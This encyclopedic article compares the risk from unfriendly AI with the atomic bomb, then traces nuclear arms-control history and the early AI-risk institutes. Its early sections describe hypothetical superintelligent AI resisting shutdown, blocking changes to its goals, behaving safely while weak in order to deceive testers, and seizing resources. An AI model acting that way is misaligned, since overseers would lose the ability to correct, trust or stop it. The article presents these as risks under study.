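# Think tanks that treat unfriendly AI as a danger on the scale of the atomic bomb

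## What is unfriendly AI, and why is it compared with the atomic bomb?

Unfriendly AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) whose goals conflict with human survival or interests. The people who gave the term its meaning worried mostly that an AI would harm people out of indifference while pursuing some other goal. Since about 2000, a group of institutes has argued that such a system could do as much harm as nuclear weapons, or more, and that the history of the atomic bomb holds lessons for dealing with it.

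These institutes fall into two overlapping groups. A futurist think tank studies technologies that do not exist yet or are at an early stage, and tries to influence what people do about them. An existential-risk institute is a research or campaign body whose main purpose is to study or reduce the risk of human extinction and comparable disasters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is both. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, is an existential-risk institute that also studies dangers other than AI. A foreign-policy institute that occasionally publishes a paper on AI does not belong to either group.

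### Friendly AI, superintelligence and existential risk

The term "friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses it for systems that are advanced enough to make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. Because the definition is based on how a system acts, a friendly AI does not need a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Most situations in which an AI kills a person would count as unfriendly, but perhaps not if the person is terminally ill and has asked to die.

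By 2010 the institute had begun to define friendly AI by its motives instead of its behaviour. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described it as AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". Behaviour alone is a weak test for a system that can rewrite its own code, because the system may behave differently afterwards.

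Most of this work is now called alignment. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. This is a looser standard than friendliness, because an AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned under this definition but unfriendly to nearly everyone else.

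Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field that matters. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. By his definition, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not superintelligent because it excelled only at chess. A corporation is not superintelligent either. It can do things that no single person can, but it is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and it performs worse than an individual in many fields.

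Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. The definition also depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, the bomb's makers had some concern that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first man-made existential risk because people then had reason to give the disaster some probability. He considered the later buildup of American and Soviet nuclear arsenals a much greater existential risk.

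### Why indifference is enough

In an example that recurs in the early literature, someone asks a superintelligent AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. More computing power improves the odds of an answer, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone, including the person who asked. Yudkowsky, who recalled hearing a version from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, listed it as the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe".

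An AI can have a goal, in the sense used here, without being conscious. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for general readers, compares such an AI to a heat-seeking missile, which steers towards its target whether or not it feels anything.

An AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system might understand that nobody wanted this and do it anyway. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, an AI that knew people would object could treat their objections as one more fact to plan around. The thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they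 liked. Bostrom thought it probably easier to build one that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

The mistake is in the goal, because the request for a proof leaves out everything else that the person asking cares about. Fixing such a request is harder than it looks. Burden and colleagues work through another of Bostrom's examples, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. If its owners instead limit the order to one million paperclips, followed by a safe shutdown, the AI can still never be completely certain of its count. Each recount and each additional piece of counting equipment raises the probability of success by a tiny amount, so the AI again has an incentive to take over the planet.

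An AI system can also learn the wrong goal during training. Engineers train a modern neural network on examples rather than programming its behaviour line by line, and the result is a large set of numbers whose workings they only partly understand. The network may learn a goal that fits the training examples but differs from what its makers intended in other situations.

Certain intermediate steps are useful to an AI whatever its final goal is. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, made this observation in 2008, and Bostrom developed it under the name of instrumental convergence. An AI with nearly any goal has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't prove theorems, for example, once someone has switched it off. It also has a reason to stop anyone from replacing its goal, because the old goal would then probably go unmet. Better algorithms, better technology and more matter and energy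 are useful for almost everything. People matter to such an AI because they might interfere with it and because it could use them as material. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky observed that a paperclip maker would not need to hate people to harm them, since they are "made out of atoms" that it could turn into paperclips.

When an ordinary program is faulty, engineers can notice the problem, turn the machine off and fix it. Each of these steps becomes less reliable as an AI becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that an unsafe AI might behave like a safe one until it was powerful, because it could not achieve its goal if it were destroyed first. Good test results would then be weak evidence that an AI was safe.

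An off switch does not settle the matter either. Burden and colleagues report an analysis by Nate Soares and others of an AI that assigns a value to every outcome, including the outcome in which its overseers press the button:

- If shutdown has too low a value compared with carrying on, the AI will resist it.
- If shutdown has too high a value, the AI will behave in ways that force people to press the button.
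- If the designers set the values so that the AI is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

None of these designs is corrigible, meaning easy for its overseers to correct. Rapid improvement in a system's abilities could make the problem worse. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at it could design still better machines. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that going from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

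Caplan accepted the paperclip argument but not the claim about speed. He thought that dangerous AI would come about mainly because governments built it on purpose, and he found this no more frightening than the bad governments that already exist. One of his readers replied that anybody who accepts the paperclip argument has already accepted that dangerous AI could arise by accident, which seems right. A more serious doubt is whether an AI would always maximise some quantity. As Burden and colleagues note, human beings do not obviously behave like that, and they are the most generally intelligent creatures known. Bostrom himself acknowledged that unlimited expansion might not benefit an AI that lacked an easy way to acquire resources or that faced rivals of similar power. The argument is therefore conditional, and is strongest for a system that pursues an open-ended goal and can overpower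 opposition.

A real event has since tested the example, in a way. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. The solar system was not destroyed, so the difficulty of a task does not by itself cause the disaster, and an AI can settle the question without first acquiring power over the physical world. The proof does not show what a system with that power and a badly chosen goal would do. It does give some reason to question Caplan's doubts about the pace of AI progress. He wrote in 2016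 that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years.

### What the comparison with the bomb claims

People who compare AI with the atomic bomb may be making any of four claims: that it could do as much harm, that scientists foresee the danger before the technology exists, that rivals race to build it, and that its builders bear a special responsibility. Some of these claims can be true without the others. An asteroid heading for Earth could do as much harm as any weapon, and astronomers might see it coming years ahead, but nobody would have built it, so the claims about rivals and responsibility would not apply.

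The potential harm from unfriendly AI should be compared with that of a general nuclear war, not a single bomb. Bostrom treated an all-out war between the superpowers as an existential risk, but a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as a lesser catastrophe. In 2002 he also listed ways intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly in order of probability, and put nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Later estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously.

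The claim about foresight relies on a famous story about nuclear energy. According to a Future of Life Institute guide, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction that makes a bomb possible. The lesson is that an eminent expert can be wrong about a distant development that someone less eminent foresees. But the guide also cites a 1955 proposal in which researchers suggested that ten men could make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer. Experts have erred in both directions, so the nuclear story supports early preparation better than it supports any particular date. Predicting a danger also doesn't always prevent it. Bostrom remarks that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union,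 but it still happened.

A race to build AI limits how careful developers can be. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned of an AI arms race in which the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win. This partly resembles the nuclear race, in which a country that lost faced an armed rival. But in a race to superintelligence, the winner might be in as much danger as the loser if neither knew how to make the system friendly.

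The case for holding AI designers responsible rests on their control over what they build. Evidence about harm, foresight or racing is not enough alone, because responsibility is a moral claim. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that it would be up to the designers of a superintelligence to specify its original motivations. The physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb but left the decision to use it to others. The makers of a superintelligence would largely determine what it did, which suggests a heavier responsibility than the physicists carried. If its goals instead emerge from training in ways that nobody chose, the makers have less control over the result, but they still choose to build a system whose goals they do not know.

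### AI as a weapon and AI that nobody controls

The term "dangerous AI" covers two different dangers. One is misuse, in which somebody uses an AI to do harm and it works as intended. The other is loss of control, in which an AI pursues a goal that its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. The Future of Life Institute's example of misuse is autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without human intervention. Its example of loss of control is a hypothetical superintelligent system that runs an ambitious project to alter the climate, wrecks ecosystems as a side effect, and treats human attempts to stop it as a threat.

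Only the misuse of AI closely resembles the bomb. A bomb's owner can use it, threaten an enemy with it, keep it in reserve or dismantle it, so everyone else's safety depends on who the owner is. Much the same is true of an AI weapon under its owner's command, but not of an AI outside anyone's control, which endangers its makers along with their enemies. A well-meaning team that makes a design mistake can produce such an AI as easily as a reckless team can.

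The closest nuclear parallel to losing control of an AI is the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Such a fire would have killed people on every side of the war, whatever the intentions of those who started it. The parallel is limited because an AI, unlike a fire, could plan to keep people from stopping it.

The two dangers can overlap. Designers of autonomous weapons have a reason to make them hard for an enemy to switch off, and the Future of Life Institute points out that their own side could then lose control of them. A superintelligence could also be dangerous even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. Bostrom feared that its creators might build it to serve only themselves, and expected it could develop weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power.

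## How did scientists and governments try to control the bomb?

Physicists were the first to try to control the atomic bomb, beginning six years before anyone had built one. They tried to keep the underlying discovery secret, and some later tried to prevent an arms race. In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority to run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. From the 1950s governments settled for narrower agreements on testing, the spread of nuclear weapons and the size of arsenals, several of which lasted for decades. Since 2015, researchers concerned about AI have repeatedly studied this history for methods to copy and mistakes to avoid.

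### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In this reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. Szilard did not yet know of any element that would behave this way, but he had recently read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic weapons lead to a world government, and he saw at once that a chain reaction could make such weapons possible. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. The philosopher Toby Ord found in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the patent had almost no effect on events.

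In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, a process now called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who would later build the first reactor, thought the conservative course was to play down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. Ord notes that the same misunderstanding has come up in discussions of AI safety, where AI researchers call it conservative to expect slow progress and safety researchers call it conservative to expect fast progress.

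In March 1939 Szilard, Fermi and the physicist Edward Teller voted on whether to publish their fission research. Fermi wanted to publish, but he lost and agreed not to. Leading American and British physicists also agreed to hold back, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, suggests that he refused because one American letter had already gone to a journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement. His team published in March and April, and the second paper showed that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the German war office started a project immediately afterwards.

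One refusal defeated the agreement. Ord connects the episode with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic member of a group in effect decides for everybody because any member can act alone. Fermi avoided the problem by accepting a majority vote, but nobody could force Joliot-Curie to follow one. There was also little left to keep secret by then. Within about a week of hearing about fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and the American physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction.

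Szilard had more success later. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976), physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete more than a year after the first attempt. Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold a finding that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. In May 1940 he also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper on how to make the element now called plutonium.

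It is less clear that any of this held Germany back. Ord thinks Fermi's silence about graphite probably forced the Germans, who had measured it inaccurately, to depend on heavy water, whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) presents evidence that German graphite was in fact too impure. If so, the Germans had better reason to reject it than the usual story suggests. Moreover, Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

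Katja Grace studied Szilard's record for MIRI. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project on average, across the different ways events might have gone. They may not have mattered much in the end, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. She drew on historical sources and two interviews, and MIRI warned that nobody had independently vetted her conclusions.

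While Szilard was urging physicists to keep quiet, he was also urging the American government to act, because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. At his request, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* credits this letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. Grace was more doubtful, since the committee that Roosevelt set up in response does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Ord's figures support her doubt, as the American programme spent $15 million in its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Before that increase, British scientists had reported that a bomb was feasible, and their colleague Mark Oliphant had flown to the United States to find out why nobody had responded.

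### How the secrets leaked

The American government had far more power to enforce secrecy than Szilard had, but even after it took charge, it could not hide everything. Soviet scientists guessed as early as 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists had begun to disappear from the journals.

Soviet spies supplied the rest. In September 1941 Moscow received a summary of all the British research, at about the same time as American scientists saw the full report. In March 1943 it learned that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, about two years after American chemists had first isolated the element. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki that August. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

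Even in wartime, key ideas leaked from some of the world's most closely guarded laboratories between roughly two months and two years after each breakthrough. Ord argues that an AI company in peacetime could hardly expect to keep its secrets longer. He therefore rejects the strategy of building powerful AI first and making it safe just before it reaches general intelligence, because rivals would be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time to work on safety.

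He himself raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully. It had an unusual supply of recruits among communist sympathisers, many of whom thought they were helping an ally. Another objection is that leaked ideas save a rival less time when it also lacks the materials. The Soviet Union had the design of the Nagasaki bomb within months but did not test its own bomb until August 1949, because it still had to find the uranium and build the factories.

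### Warnings from inside the project

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the period from 1944 to 1951, points out that his memorandum did not explain how control would work in practice, leaving out stages, verification and the fate of existing weapons. Churchill rejected the idea outright. The Allies would have lost little by making the offer, since Soviet spies were already inside the project, though it might not have prevented the Cold War.

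In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the Secretary of War the Franck Report, named after their chairman, the German-born physicist James Franck. They argued that the American monopoly could last only a few years because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. They believed that only an international agreement could give lasting protection, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make one harder to reach. Other countries would have little reason to trust a government that had prepared such a weapon in secret, used it without warning and then asked everyone to give it up. The group suggested demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries in a desert or on a barren island. Even if agreement was impossible, they thought the United States would do better to keep the bomb secret for longer, because using it would start an arms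 race.

The government asked its own panel of four scientists, among them Oppenheimer and Fermi, whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. They reluctantly concluded that it could not. On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the full surrender terms and refused them. The petition never reached him. According to Physics Today, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had once wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk, but the Secretary of War prevented it.

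The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 ended the secrecy that had kept these arguments private. Within months scientists at the project's main sites had formed associations, which joined to form the Federation of American Scientists. In December Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped write the Franck Report, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago to inform the public about the danger. The movement's clearest victory was in domestic policy. It opposed a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put American nuclear research under a civilian commission.

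Ord credits the atomic scientists with considerable foresight and some notable successes, but does not think they clearly made the world better overall. Many had joined the project to keep Hitler from having the only bomb, and their technical work there also sped up the Soviet programme.

### A world authority for atomic energy

International control became American policy in less than a year. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb, a war that had discredited ordinary diplomacy, the international bodies that governments were setting up anyway, and the prestige of the scientists. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official there, to prepare a proposal, and a group of consultants worked out the details. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired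 the consultants, and Oppenheimer was their leading scientist. The Acheson-Lilienthal report appeared in March.

The consultants began from the view that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium. If every country could own reactors and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to detect the moment at which someone diverted material from a legal plant to an illegal bomb. The consultants therefore proposed that no country should own such plants at all. They would belong to a new body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would:

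- own and operate all uranium and thorium mines, and the plants that refined the ore;
- run every activity that could lead directly to a weapon;
- supply countries with fuel that they supposedly could not use in bombs, for power stations that it would license and inspect;
- carry out its own research, including research on weapons.

This arrangement made cheating much easier to recognise. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) explains that a country with an enrichment plant would already be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The research was meant to keep the authority's staff at the front of the field so that they would recognise a new route to the bomb.

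The consultants also planned for the authority's collapse. They wanted its plants spread among many countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs and nobody would gain a decisive lead. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in stages, but would keep making weapons until the authority existed.

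Two of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants believed they could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which is not possible in the way they imagined. They also thought uranium was rare. The United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but low-grade ore turned out to be plentiful, and by the 1950s no organization could realistically have controlled all the mines. Even with Soviet agreement, the plan would have needed major changes within a decade.

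### What Baruch changed, and why Moscow refused

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch was unwilling to merely deliver other people's work, and he made the plan tougher. He presented his version on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied by proposing the steps in nearly the opposite order.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
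|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Private industry has a larger role, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handover in stages once the authority exists | Disposal only after controls are working | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | Openness and a balance of plants among countries | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack | Penalties under each country's own law |
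| Security Council veto | Left open | None on atomic matters | Kept |

The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse. The plan would have sent foreign inspectors into a closed country, and Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium resources as an early step. The Soviet Union would have revealed valuable military information while the United States still had its bombs. The Americans could later have abandoned the plan having given up very little, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union was also already working on its own bomb, so a freeze would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to make one. American officials found the Gromyko Plan just as one-sided, because the United States would have had to disarm first and trust that nobody was building bombs in secret.

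Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto. With a veto, the Soviet Union, the only other country likely to build a bomb, could have blocked its own punishment. But the veto probably mattered less than either side claimed. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction was the threat of war, which other governments could make without a Security Council vote.

Neither side tried hard to find a compromise. Groves told officials that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, although two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another country might catch up in four. Groves could win such arguments because he controlled the secret information. Baruch thought that the United States could insist on its terms because "we've got it and they haven't". By the middle of 1946, both the American and Soviet governments were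 negotiating mainly for propaganda. Even Oppenheimer gave up, and in 1947 asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions could not defeat the plan in the commission, but they signaled that the Soviet Union would veto it in the Security Council, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech and, as Bush and Conant had feared, far sooner than Groves had predicted. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

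Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes could have been enough to produce the failure. They still find the episode somewhat encouraging, because an idea that would normally have sounded naive became the official policy of the most powerful country in the world, partly because hard-headed officials had their own reasons to support it. That support was weak and disappeared as soon as relations with Moscow got worse. They also warn that secrecy can distort decisions, as it did when Groves overruled people who were not allowed to see his evidence.

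Their main caveat is that the whole period is in effect a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the outcome. They also had far fewer historical studies of Soviet decisions than of American ones. They therefore put less weight on the outcome than on how people behaved, which seems the right way to use the case. The defeat of the Baruch Plan shows how an offer can fail when one side has the technology, the other expects to get it soon, and the proposed order of steps favours whoever wrote the plan, but it cannot show that international control of a dangerous technology is impossible.

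### From abolition to arms control

After 1946 people who worried about the bomb lowered their aims, and some scientists tried to keep the two sides talking. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Einstein had signed shortly before his death, asking scientists from both blocs to meet and discuss the danger. In July 1957, 22 of them met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, Canada, and a businessman from the village paid for the meeting. At the Pugwash conferences that followed, Soviet and Western scientists regularly discussed technical questions that their governments could not easily raise. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 once it seemed clear that Germany would not build a bomb, ran the organisation for many years and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it.

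Analysts at RAND, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, studied how to live with the weapons. In the 1950s they developed much of the theory of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by a credible threat of severe retaliation. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician there, studied the bases of American bombers and found that a surprise attack could destroy many of them on the ground. He argued that a large arsenal deters an enemy only if enough of it would survive to strike back. If both sides have such a force, neither can gain by attacking first, which came to be called mutual assured destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling, who spent a year at RAND, added that enemies in this position have a common interest in limiting weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, so arms control could be useful even if nobody expected to abolish the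 bomb.

Governments also revived a small part of the Acheson-Lilienthal idea. In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully, which led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the IAEA as a weaker version of Baruch's authority. The agency sets standards, helps countries use nuclear energy, and inspects material to check that nobody has diverted it to weapons, but it does not own the world's mines and plants. Shared technology could also help countries make weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, for example, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

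In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections it would take to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Radioactive fallout decreased, but they continued to develop new weapons by testing underground. A complete test ban followed in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

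The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was meant to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that in the early 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might acquire the bomb by 1973, and many others later as costs fell. The treaty allows the five countries that had tested a bomb by the start of 1967 to keep their weapons, but they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 190 countries have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Of the eight on McNamara's list, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any, and South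 Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

In *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND tried to explain why the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. Hatz (2025) includes their argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 studies that apply nuclear history to AI. In 1946 the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By the late 1960s the superpowers could each destroy the other, and both stood to lose if more countries got the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a plan which locks in one country's lead in AI will not look fair to its rivals. They think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be.

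The timing fits this explanation, because serious talks began in 1965, when both superpowers had large arsenals. But the superpowers also had to concede much less under the NPT than under the Baruch Plan. The plan would eventually have required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors, whereas the NPT let both keep every weapon they had. Mutual vulnerability also does not explain why so many other countries agreed to go without the bomb. Some relied on American or Soviet protection, and others wanted civilian nuclear technology or did not want their neighbours to have the bomb. With only one failure and one success to compare, it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

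The superpowers then began to limit their own arsenals.

| Agreement | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers; a companion treaty restricted missile defences | The freeze ran for five years; the United States left the companion treaty in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Equal ceilings on missile launchers and bombers | Never ratified, though both sides largely kept to it for several years |
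| INF, 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers, under the treaty's counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

The restriction on missile defences follows from RAND's theory. A country that could shoot down its enemy's retaliation might think it safe to attack first, so both sides agreed to remain vulnerable to retaliation. The INF treaty was the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it.

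The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. According to Williams, it had fallen to 27,000 by 2005, and it was down to around 12,000 by the mid-2020s. Treaties produced only part of this reduction. The end of the Cold War and the breakup of the Soviet Union also contributed, and in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without waiting for a treaty.

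### The system in 2026

Most of the limits on the two largest arsenals have now gone. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. In May the members of the NPT ended their review conference without agreeing on a final document, even after the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The two previous conferences, in 2015 and 2022, also ended without agreement.

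The NPT remains in force, and the IAEA still carries out inspections. But the nuclear powers are putting their effort into weapons and defences. The United States plans a large expansion of its missile defences, which the 1972 treaty would have forbidden. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal, and in July China tested a missile over the Pacific.

Perry World House doubts that anyone can rebuild the Cold War model of arms control for three major nuclear powers. The United States and the Soviet Union could settle for rough equality. If the United States wants enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, it will want more than either has, and neither has much reason to accept a treaty that allows it fewer weapons than the United States.

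## Which institutes first saw AI as a danger on that scale?

The oldest of these institutes is MIRI, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and set out to build a friendly AI. By 2014 there were five more. The institutes drew on the older traditions of professional forecasting, much of which grew out of nuclear planning in the 1950s, and transhumanism, a movement to help people live longer and think better through technology.

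### Forecasting for nuclear war

Novelists wrote about the end of humanity long before anyone studied it professionally. *A Brief History of Existential Risk and the People Who Worked to Mitigate It* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) credits the English writer Samuel Butler with the first mention, in 1863, of self-improving machines causing human extinction. It also describes a 1901 book of predictions by H. G. Wells, the novelist who later inspired Szilard, as a founding text of futures research.

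Forecasting became a profession at RAND. In 1951 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts there to imagine themselves as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. The experts never met, but they received more information and revised their estimates over several rounds, until the range narrowed to 167 to 360. This procedure, the Delphi method, became a standard way to forecast technology. In 1964 Helmer and a colleague used it to ask, among other things, when a machine would score above 150 on an intelligence test.

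Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, preferred scenarios, detailed stories about how a crisis might unfold. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer that would automatically set off enough bombs to kill everyone on Earth if the Soviet Union attacked. It would be a cheap and frightening deterrent, but Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it. The institutes later raised much the same objection to superintelligence, which, unlike Kahn's machine, might not follow its instructions.

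Kahn left RAND in 1961 and co-founded the Hudson Institute in New York State. The institute worked on nuclear strategy and later on general forecasts of the future. Neither organisation treated AI as a threat to humanity in those years, but they made it respectable to study disasters that had never happened and to use expert judgement where there were no statistics.

### Nanotechnology and Bill Joy

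Christine Peterson and the engineer Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. The book is about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, some of which might be able to copy themselves. Drexler argued that self-copying machines could be more powerful than nuclear weapons, because a nuclear arsenal requires rare isotopes and large factories, while a single speck made of common elements might be enough to destroy all life.

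Drexler also expected an arms race. The first country to combine such machines with advanced AI might quickly overpower all the others. He did not want to ban the technology, because he thought somebody else would then develop it. He hoped that democracies would develop it first and build defences. In 2000 the institute published safety guidelines that told developers not to make devices that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

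In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy compared nuclear weapons with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He argued that governments could keep some control over the bomb because building it took scarce materials and huge plants. The new technologies mostly needed knowledge, and their products might copy themselves, so a small group could cause destruction on a scale that had once required a state.

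Joy used the history of the Manhattan Project and the Baruch Plan to warn about scientists who let the momentum of their work carry them along. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up some technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check compliance, roughly as they might for biological weapons, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct.

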